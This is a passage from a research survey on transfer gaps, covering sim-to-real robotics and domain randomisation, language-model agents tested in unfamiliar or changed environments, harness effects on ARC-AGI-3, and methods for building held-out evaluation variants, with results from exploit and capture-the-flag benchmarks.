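An early remedy was to make the simulator less exact, so that a controller could not depend on its fine details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural networks to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, in two tasks: driving around without hitting obstacles and approaching a lamp. They simulated the sensors and motors with no noise, with about as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or with twice that much. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, then tested the resulting controllers on the robot and rated how closely each one's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour, on a scale up to 10.

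| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller that evolved in simulation without noise circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. This worked because the simulated robot responded identically every time. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects, which the controller could not detect on one side. The controller's success at avoiding obstacles in simulation was brittle because it depended on every turn being the same.

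Controllers could also come to depend on noise when the simulator had too much of it. One controller steered by two light sensors, whose readings were too weak to drive the robot forward when it faced the lamp. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings enough to move it forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

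The method therefore depends on developers knowing roughly how noisy the real robot is. Jakobi and colleagues also hoped that noise would mask the simulator's other errors, but found only inconclusive support for this. Noise seems unlikely to mask an error that always favours the same behaviour, such as letting a robot slide along walls. The measured level of noise did best on both tasks, but the ratings were subjective and came from the researchers themselves.

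### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation goes further and varies the simulated world itself. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested the hypothesis that, with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like one more variation (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). They trained networks to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. The training images had random, unrealistic colours and patterns, random lighting and camera positions, and up to ten distractor objects.

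On 480 real photographs, the networks' average error was around 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Even so, a robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Standard motion-planning software controlled the arm, so the experiment shows that vision transferred but provides little evidence about whether learned movement would.

The choice of what to vary mattered a lot. When Tobin and colleagues left distractors out of training, the error on real scenes with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while the error for an object alone on the table rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm.

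Muratore and colleagues tested whether learned movement also transfers from simulation to real machines, using two balancing tasks. One machine tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained some policies on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values and others on many simulators with randomised physics. The single-simulator policies solved both tasks in simulation, but failed in 38 of 40 trials on the real plate and in all 10 on the real cart. The policies trained with randomised physics succeeded in most of their trials without further training.

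Muratore and colleagues' own training method, SPOTA, also tests policies on fresh simulators. After training a candidate policy, SPOTA draws new simulators from the population, trains reference policies on them, and measures how much better those policies perform there than the candidate. If the candidate could plausibly fall too far short, training starts again with more simulators. This can catch overfitting to the sampled simulators, but the researchers acknowledge that it assumes the population covers the real machine, which nobody can guarantee. Every policy transferred less well to the cart, and they suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear that their simulator did not model.

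### When reality lies outside the randomised range

Randomised training looks for the policy with the highest value of

Σ ν(ξ) J(θ, ξ), summed over all parameter settings,

where ν(ξ) is the probability of drawing setting ξ. If the real robot's setting has probability zero, performance there contributes nothing to the sum. Two policies could have identical training scores and behave very differently on the robot, and training would have no reason to favour the better one. A policy may still cope with settings just outside the range if small changes in the physics make little difference to what it should do.

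In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) use a simulated pendulum to demonstrate the problem. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for reality. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, whereas the initial guess for both was 1.0. Scores on this task are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Training | Score on the hidden pendulum |
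|---|---|
| Initial guess only | −771 |
| Randomised within 50% of the guess, so mass at most 1.5 | −764 |
| Randomised from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the true values | −749 |
| Parameters estimated from ten measurement runs, no randomisation | −344 |

The range in the second row stops short of the true mass, and randomising within it made almost no difference. The third row shows that including the true values in the range may not be enough either. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to one policy trained for the whole range being mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they note that it may have needed longer training. Conditions favoured measurement here, since only two numbers were unknown and the simulator used the right equations. Randomising around the guess did help when the true values were further from it.

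*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives a more favorable result for wide ranges. It proves that, under certain conditions, the loss from not knowing the real parameters grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step becomes negligible as tasks get longer. A policy with memory can gradually identify its environment. But this result also requires the real environment to be among those the simulators represent.

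Sometimes no setting makes the simulator match reality. In *PGDG*'s (2026) experiments, two-armed robots handled cardboard objects that the simulator treated as rigid. The real cardboard compressed and its edges became rounded, which lowered the friction, and unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure. Developers could include lower friction in the simulated range, but the simulated box would still be rigid. Automatic domain randomisation adjusts each parameter's range according to how well the policy does at the ends of that range, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that it too can vary only the parameters that developers selected.

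### Checks on real hardware

Errors common to all the simulators show up only when someone runs the policy on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the policy in the real world, then adjusting the simulator and retraining. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) automates part of this by using a policy's scores on the real system to choose the ranges over which simulator parameters are randomised. Hardware tests still rely on the test robot and its surroundings resembling those in later use. Once developers have tuned a policy to the results, that robot also becomes a visible configuration.

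Aljalbout and colleagues cite striking successes in transfer from simulation, such as four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human champions in races. Handling objects remains harder. In *DEXTERA* (2026), policies trained only in simulation averaged 62.4% success there, but 35.0%, 15.8% and 36.7% on real robots for the three learning methods tested. *HuGo* (2026) reports better results for a humanoid robot whose control programs were written by a language model. The best programs for two tasks succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of real trials, close to their rates in simulation, but some other programs succeeded less often on the real robot than in simulation. Each program had only 15 trials, and reporting the best of three may overstate the method's success for the same reason as in the example of the ten policies.

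Simulator errors can also make a good policy look bad. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found this in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. In one run, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 metres per second. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and removed the overlap in a single time step. A similar correction had propelled Cheney's vibrating robots, but here it caused a correct placement to be recorded as a failure. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which had access to the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

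Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection. With a smaller threshold, a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 runs on five container tasks, up from 89. The fix also changed the ranking of five models to match their order on a real robot. HyVLA, which had ranked first in the original engine, succeeded in 94 of 100 runs after the fix. The difference from LingBot-VA's 98 could be due to chance, and HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further runs.

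## Do language-model agents carry their skills to unfamiliar environments?

Unlike most of the game-playing agents and robot controllers described so far, a language-model agent uses a model trained on a vast amount of text, so it may start with information about how shops, networks or file systems usually work. This presumably helped the prompted agent in NetSecGame, which was not trained in that environment. But developers now also train language-model agents by reinforcement learning, often in only a few environments, which could make their skills more specific again.

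### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested whether skills carry over between four text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product in an online shop), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target on a grid) and SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory). They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in one environment and tested it in all four, repeating each experiment three times. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so they began with a warm-up in which it imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in percent.

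| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points and lowered it in every other environment. The average loss elsewhere was 6.7 points after training on ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld. These losses are relative to the same model before training, which is the fair comparison because the task changes along with the environment. For the same reason, they are not transfer gaps in the strict sense.

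Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that would explain the order. The two environments with the smallest losses, SciWorld and Sokoban, both give the agent a lot of text at each step (about 2,900 and 3,100 characters) and require long plans. ALFWorld gives it only about 1,600 characters, and WebShop tasks take fewer steps. Realism did not explain the order, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, caused smaller losses than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores.

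With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same order, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. One rival explanation is that agents that learn more also forget more, since training on SciWorld produced both the smallest gain and the smallest losses elsewhere. To test this, they trained the Sokoban agent for longer, until its gain on Sokoban reached 68 points. Its average loss in the other environments rose to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost by the ALFWorld agent, which had gained 61. The amount learned therefore seems to affect forgetting, but not to explain all of it. The longer training also cut the Sokoban agent's success rate in SciWorld to 9.7%, slightly below that of the ALFWorld agent.

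In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues added random, irrelevant text to half of the training episodes, such as a remark that the wall is blue, without changing the tasks. This resembles domain randomisation in robotics. Across two starting models, success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The WebShop agent's success in ALFWorld, for instance, rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. That was the only one of the 15 scores to end above its level before training, so the added text mostly limited how much training reduced success in other environments. It is unclear whether the agents benefited from more text or from text that kept changing. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time would help to distinguish these explanations.

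Step-by-step reasoning also made a large difference. When the researchers switched it off for ALFWorld agents trained from the starting model that had not had the warm-up, success in ALFWorld rose from 73% to 77%, but success in WebShop fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. Someone comparing the agents only in ALFWorld would have chosen the one that transferred worse. However, some agents did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

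The warm-up affected what the agents forgot. Training on Sokoban lowered success in WebShop by 19 points without the warm-up and by 4 points with it. But the warm-up had left out Sokoban, and agents that went through it before training on ALFWorld and WebShop lost 4 to 5 points in Sokoban, while those that skipped the warm-up lost nothing. Whether an environment is unfamiliar to an agent therefore depends on every stage of its training, and an outside evaluator may know little about the earlier stages.

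### A study in which most transfer was positive

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a more encouraging result. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were each trained in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) or BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). For the larger model, 15 of the 20 scores in environments outside training went up, but the average change was only +3.4 points, compared with +41 in the training environments.

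Skills transferred best between environments that called for similar behaviour. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details, a habit that is useful in both environments. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment was far stronger. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

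The two studies found opposite effects even on a pair of environments they share. After training on ALFWorld, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 30.5 in one study and rose from 28.6 to 34.3 in the other. The studies used different models, different preparation and somewhat different scoring, so the two environments alone evidently don't determine the direction of transfer. In both studies, the gain in the training environment was many times larger than any average gain in other environments.

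Developers can also train an agent on several environments. When Xi and colleagues trained an agent on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training this way makes more environments familiar to the agent, but it did not reliably help in new ones. When an agent that had trained on TextCraft but not WebShop was then trained on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

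BabyAI also stood out in the single-environment runs, where training on it lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the smaller model, trained with the same list, improved on WebShop from 15.3 to 28.4, which their explanation does not predict.

A small student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI with and without the list. With either interface, success after training reached about 32% on BabyAI and stayed at 1.3% in ALFWorld. Both agents also performed reasonably well on BabyAI when the list was missing at test time. These results are only weak evidence against dependence on the list, because the students trained one agent per interface, the gain on BabyAI was just 5 points, and success in ALFWorld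 was already too low to fall much. They did not test WebShop, where the large drop had occurred.

### When a familiar environment changes

An agent can also meet something unfamiliar in an environment it mostly knows. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, found something each solution relied on, and changed it while keeping the instructions and the grader the same. For example, an agent might save its results to a folder it assumes it can write to. In the changed version, the folder is read-only, and the agent has to restore access or find another way.

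Changing the tasks lowered average success across seven models from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. On the first set, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict which agents would do well on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% versus 92.7%) but much lower on the changed ones (61.9% versus 74.7%).

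These drops may not be typical of real-world changes, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a known solution. Some changed tasks also require more work than the originals. To see how much of the loss came from having to discover the change, the researchers told the agents what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered 72% of the loss on average. At least part of the remaining loss came from the difficulty of the changed tasks themselves.

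Agents can notice that an environment has changed without adapting to it. A grader built on GPT-5.5 judged that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47%. Weaker agents more often retried what had already failed. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of agents failing to use information. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

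Training on changed environments helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, succeed in them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, the model reached 59.8% on original tasks and 29.5% on changed ones. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same automated process had produced the changes in training and testing, so this is strong evidence only about changes of that kind. On a different set of terminal tasks, the success rate on changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

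Perhaps agents cope badly with change because they learn little about an environment beyond what the current task needs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had agents carry out tasks in 30 text adventures and then quizzed them on where objects were, how rooms connected and which doors were locked. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. Agents did worst on facts they could learn only by trying something, such as whether a box was locked.

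Qwen3-32B's quiz score may not mean that it understood the environments better, because the scoring could also favor agents that explore less. If an agent had never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct answer was that the question could not be answered. An agent that explores less gets more of these questions and might score well just by admitting ignorance. The quiz does show that agents that do better at tasks don't always know more about the environment. It doesn't show whether agents with more knowledge transfer better, because the researchers never changed the environments and tested the agents again.

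In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) changed conditions while the agent was acting. The agent had to collect three keys and leave a grid through a door, and it could see only nearby squares. Every 25 steps, the environment could change how reliable actions were and how much energy they used. It could also move the agent every 50 steps, and at step 100 the agent's abilities got worse. Four of the five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 22% to 50% of games, depending on the model and grid size. The fifth, Qwen3, almost never succeeded.

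These scores are low, but the main experiment has no undisturbed version of the game, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered them. Successful games by the four stronger models took 23 to 85 steps on average, so many probably ended before the change at step 100. The ranking of the models varied with grid size, though with 50 games per size some of that variation is likely chance. Separate tests of each disturbance used only five games per setting. The more recent *AdaExploreBench* (2026), whose hidden rules change during a test, also found that agents were limited in exploring and in revising their conclusions.

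### Operating systems and file paths

In all these experiments, the agent's behaviour could also depend on details that the researchers did not consider part of the test. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes running the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models. For the same task, several of the models chose Python or Node.js on Linux and Microsoft's .NET on Windows. An agent's instructions usually include the operating system and the working folder, so it can react to both. It must also use a different command language on each system, and according to Microsoft, models write the Unix one more fluently.

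Names in file paths may have a similar effect. Microsoft tested which cloud provider an agent would choose by default, and the agent chose Microsoft's own, Azure. But the test ran under a user called "azureuser", which appeared in every path, so Microsoft could not tell whether the name had caused the choice. Rerunning the test under a neutral name would have been a simple check. Folders with names such as "poc", short for proof of concept, also seemed to lead agents to leave out login checks and other protections.

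Microsoft's comparison shows that these details can change what an agent builds, but without success rates it can't show whether they change how often the agent succeeds. The comparison is still a reason to treat the operating system and paths as part of the configuration, along with the rest of the interface.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

The software that connects a model to its environment, often called a harness, can matter even more. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to try actions to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games.

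ARC Prize, which runs the test, now reports results for two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features the developer designed for its model. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

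On games outside the public set, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. These results are strong evidence that language-model agents can do more than repeat what worked in training. However, the games share a format, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world.

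One possible explanation for the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is that the adapted setup reveals ability that the standard one hides. OpenAI argued for this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

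Alternatively, the adapted setup may supply part of the ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this view in its title. Deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game, and the standard setup leaves that to the model. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. When OpenAI published its results, The Decoder reported that ARC Prize also defended the standard setup as the fairer way to compare developers.

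For these two settings, the first reading seems closer to the truth. They contain no information about any game, and they preserve reasoning the model produced itself. They are also not enough for a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol had both and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. But the standard score is still useful, because anyone whose software discards the model's reasoning should expect performance closer to it. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.0% in the adapted setup.

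The second reading becomes more plausible the more a setup contributes to solving the games. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The model wrote these tools itself, but a setup that people designed around the public games could contain their own solutions to those games. Particle News reported that a custom setup from Duke University brought Claude to 97.1% on a version of one game. To find out whether that setup would help with other games, evaluators would have to run it on games its designers had never seen. They would also have to run several models in it to see how much of the score depends on the model.

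## How should held-out variants be built?

Suppose agent B, which repaired the visible web service 80% of the time, fails on another company's server. The cause could be a different folder, an older operating system, a missing permission or a second fault that nobody had noticed. A held-out variant tells evaluators more than a random server does, because they know what they changed and have checked that the task is still possible. For the web service, they could proceed as follows:

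1. State the claim to be tested. For example, the agent can repair a Linux web service that crashes at start because it doesn't load its settings file, wherever that file is.
2. List what must stay fixed and what may change. The fault, the goal, the agent's permissions and the time limit stay the same. The folder, the names of the file and the service, and the wording of the log may change, preferably to values that developers can't guess.
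3. Generate the variants. A program picks new values for the free details and builds a machine with them. It has to change each detail everywhere it appears. If it moves the file but another program still looks in the old folder, the machine has a second fault.
4. Confirm that each variant can be solved. The grader should fail the untouched service and pass it once a script has applied a correct patch. If the old patch passes too, the variant has changed nothing that matters to that patch.
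5. Match the difficulty. People or other models attempt both the visible machine and the variants. If they also do much worse on the variants, the variants are harder.
6. Hide the variants from the agent and its developers.
7. Run the final test. The agent starts afresh several times on each variant and on the visible machine, with the same limits throughout.
8. Retire whatever the test has exposed. Once developers know the new folders, those machines are visible configurations.

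Step 2 takes the most judgement. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for testing agents that defend computer networks. Evaluators keep whatever a report of a real attack specifies and may vary anything it doesn't. If a ransomware attack requires Windows domain services, every variant has them, but the monitoring software can differ. For the web service, evaluators can apply the same rule to the claim instead of a report. The claim mentions Linux, so every variant runs Linux, but it doesn't specify the folder, so that can vary.

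### What each kind of change can show

The table assumes that a variant has passed the checks in steps 4 and 5.

| Change | In the web-service example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | The settings file is in another folder | The agent reused a detail it had learned instead of looking it up |
| Sizes and data | The log has a million lines instead of a hundred | The agent's method works only on small cases, or it ran out of time |
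| Software versions | The service uses a newer release of its web framework | The agent's knowledge covers only some releases |
| Interface | The log arrives as rows of a table instead of plain text | The agent may know how to make the repair but has trouble reading or operating the new form |
| Defences | The service's account can read only certain folders | The agent's skill does not extend to protected systems |
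| Removal of one route | The log no longer identifies the faulty line | The agent had only one way of finding the fault |

Changing names and addresses is a good place to start, because it should barely affect a competent agent's performance. Such changes can also test a finished solution. ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, runs each solution on several random memory layouts. A solution containing an address copied from one run therefore fails, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

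Larger changes are more likely to alter the task itself. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym* that another version or build of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can behave so differently that an attack needs a new strategy. Evaluators should keep the version fixed if their claim is about one version, and expect some variants to be harder if it covers all versions.

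Removing a route is informative only if another one remains, as it did when Singh and colleagues made a folder read-only.

### Single changes and combinations

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the player has to recover a secret text, the flag. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 such puzzles written in Python and wrote a program that turned each into a family of 24 versions, including the original. The versions differ in how the code looks but not in what it does, so the same method solves all of them, which the researchers confirmed with reference solutions. They tested nine models, some at two levels of reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, which makes 1,040 attempts for each row of the table.

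| Change to the code | Attempts that found the flag |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions that have no effect | 95.1% |
| Added functions that do nothing useful | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| All four additions and new names | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code, from an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

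The four additions lowered scores by a total of 17 percentage points when tested separately, but by 34 when combined. The researchers kept the total amount of added code close to that of a single addition, so the larger drop wasn't simply due to having more to read. Renaming lowered scores by less than 1 point by itself, but by a further 8 points on top of the four additions. Testing each change alone would have greatly underestimated the effect of combining them.

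Changing one thing at a time is the best way to identify a cause, because only that change or chance can explain a drop. Changing many things at once is closer to deployment, where a new server differs from the old one in dozens of ways, but any of those differences could then explain a failure. Evaluators also can't test every combination of changes. Honarvar and colleagues arranged their versions as a tree, in which each version differs from its parent by one step. This let them measure a change both alone and combined with others, using only 24 versions.

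For the web service, evaluators could start with variants that change everything and, where the agent fails, restore one detail at a time. If B succeeds again once the file is back in its old folder, then moving the file was at least part of why B failed.

The puzzle results are better evidence about effort than about memorisation. Renaming made almost no difference, so the agents apparently did not depend on familiar names. The big losses came from code that takes longer to understand. With all four additions, the agents nearly doubled their use of tools. In 97.9% of all failures, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and only 1.1% came from repeated wrong answers. A higher limit might have turned some of these failures into successes.

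Two features of the puzzles make the scores harder to interpret. First, agents could solve three of the 16 puzzles in any version just by running the file. If they always did so, they succeeded in only about 12% of attempts at the other 13 after obfuscation. Second, all versions of a puzzle behave identically and so presumably contain the same flag, which means an agent that remembered the flag from the public original could pass every version. The low scores on obfuscated code suggest that this was rare, but putting a new flag in each version would have ruled it out.

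### ARENA: the same attack in three kinds of log

Barbieri and colleagues divide a test of a defending agent into five parts: the attack, the environment, the observations, the agent and the rules it must follow. Here "environment" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere. It covers the computers under attack, but their logs count as observations. Evaluators can change one part and keep the other four the same.

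The experiment changes only the logs. A simulated ransomware attack produces 11 events. Five are attack steps, three are unrelated, and three are legitimate actions that resemble attack steps. The researchers wrote the same events in the formats of three monitoring products. Elastic and Splunk use different field names, but both keep the facts about an event together. Osquery puts a program and its network connection in separate rows linked by an identification number. The agent has to detect each attack step and trace it to the program responsible.

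| Agent | Elastic | Splunk | Osquery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that reads each record separately | 5 detected, 5 traced | 5 detected, 5 traced | 5 detected, 3 traced |
| Script that also links records | 5 detected, 5 traced | 5 detected, 5 traced | 5 detected, 5 traced |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 detected, 5 traced | 5 detected, 5 traced | 1 detected, 1 traced |

An evaluator who counted only detections would have seen no difference between the two scripts. The controls show that the first script missed two steps because it failed to link records. A reference program with access to the true record of events traced all five steps in every format, so the osquery logs contained the evidence. The second script, which differs from the first only in its ability to link records, recovered both missing steps. When the researchers varied the number of legitimate lookalikes, the number of false alarms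 changed for both scripts, but the loss in tracing did not.

The experiment also shows how a resource limit can be mistaken for a lack of skill. Osquery spreads the 11 events over 16 rows, and both scripts exceeded the standard reading allowance there. ARENA records such overruns separately from tracing errors. A test that stopped agents at the limit might have failed even the script that got everything right.

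The result was nearly certain in advance, because the researchers wrote one script that could link records and one that couldn't. It shows that the method can trace a loss to its cause, but not how common this weakness is in real agents. Claude's result is more surprising and harder to explain. Failing to link records can't be the whole reason, because one of the scripts detected all five steps without linking any records. Barbieri and colleagues included Claude to check that their system works with a real model. They report no repeated runs, so chance may have played a part.

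### ExploitGym with and without defences

ExploitGym has 898 instances, each built around a real flaw that has since been fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to develop an attack that reads a protected flag. A second agent then judges whether the attack used the given flaw, and the attack counts as a success only if it did.

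For each instance, evaluators can turn on or off standard defences such as the random placement of a program in memory. Wang and colleagues first ran seven models with the defences off and a two-hour limit. They then turned the defences on and reran each model on the instances it had solved. The arrows show how many successes remained.

| Model | All instances | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
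|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 → 45 | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 → 21 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 → 3 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Four other models, added together | 38 → 0 | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

Of 369 successes without defences, 69 remained when defences were enabled. Mythos Preview kept a far larger share of its V8 successes than GPT-5.5 did, but a smaller share of its kernel successes.

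The other 300 aren't brittle in the same way as B's repairs, because defences are meant to make attacks harder, whereas moving a settings file shouldn't make a repair harder. A model that succeeds only when defences are off can still attack unprotected software, which is a real but more limited capability.

Some of the 300 may have had nothing to do with defences. Each model had only one attempt per instance, and Wang and colleagues reran only the successes. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 instances would solve about 50, then about 25 of those on a second run with nothing changed, which would look as if something had blocked half of its attacks. Rerunning the solved instances with the defences still off would measure this effect. Models might also have solved some of the instances they first missed if those had been rerun with defences on.

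The benchmark also does not include reference solutions for every instance, because they are so hard to write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws may be impossible to exploit, and more could be with defences on. Each defence can be switched on or off separately, but the published results have the standard defences on together, so they can't show which defence stopped an attack.

Newer models do much better on the main test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original study. The comparison is rough because OpenAI removed the time limit and the set of instances has changed. The set had 869 instances by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's announcement gives one score per model, so it doesn't separate results with and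 without defences.

### When the variant is harder or broken

A lower score on a held-out variant doesn't by itself show that an agent is brittle, because the variant may be harder than the original or impossible to solve. OpenAI's ExploitBench results are open to this objection. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI worried its models had learned about the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training, so the company built a new set from 20 V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on the new set, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

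Those drops could mean that the models had memorised much of the original benchmark or that the new set was harder, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. OpenAI concedes that some of the new flaws may not permit a full attack under the test conditions. It also attributes Sol's 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

Reference solutions would at least have identified the impossible cases, but they are a poor measure of difficulty and can succeed on a broken variant. In the web-service example, the script that applies the correct patch might look up the folder in the evaluators' own list. The variant would then pass the check even if nothing on the machine allowed an agent to find the file. A person or another model therefore has to solve the variant too, with only the information and permissions that the agent will have.

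The same people or models can provide an estimate of how much harder the variants are. Evaluators subtract the control's loss from the agent's:

adjusted gap = [P(agent, visible) − P(agent, held-out)] − [P(control, visible) − P(control, held-out)].

Suppose engineers who have never seen any of the machines repair 90% of the visible ones and 80% of the variants. Their success rate drops 10 points and B's drops 70, so the variants' extra difficulty doesn't explain 60 points of B's drop.

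This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers B's and the engineers' scores by about the same number of points. That assumption fails near the ends of the scale, because a control that already fails almost every task can't score much lower on the variants. The control also has to be equally unfamiliar with both sets. For ExploitBench, a model old enough to know none of the flaws would probably be too weak to exploit them, so human experts might be the only useful control.

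Evaluators can also use models' results to revise their difficulty estimates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes estimating each challenge's difficulty before a run and adjusting it afterwards to reflect models' solutions and partial progress. If evaluators do this for held-out variants, they should exclude the results of the agent under test. Otherwise they could relabel every variant it failed as hard, which would hide any sign of brittleness.

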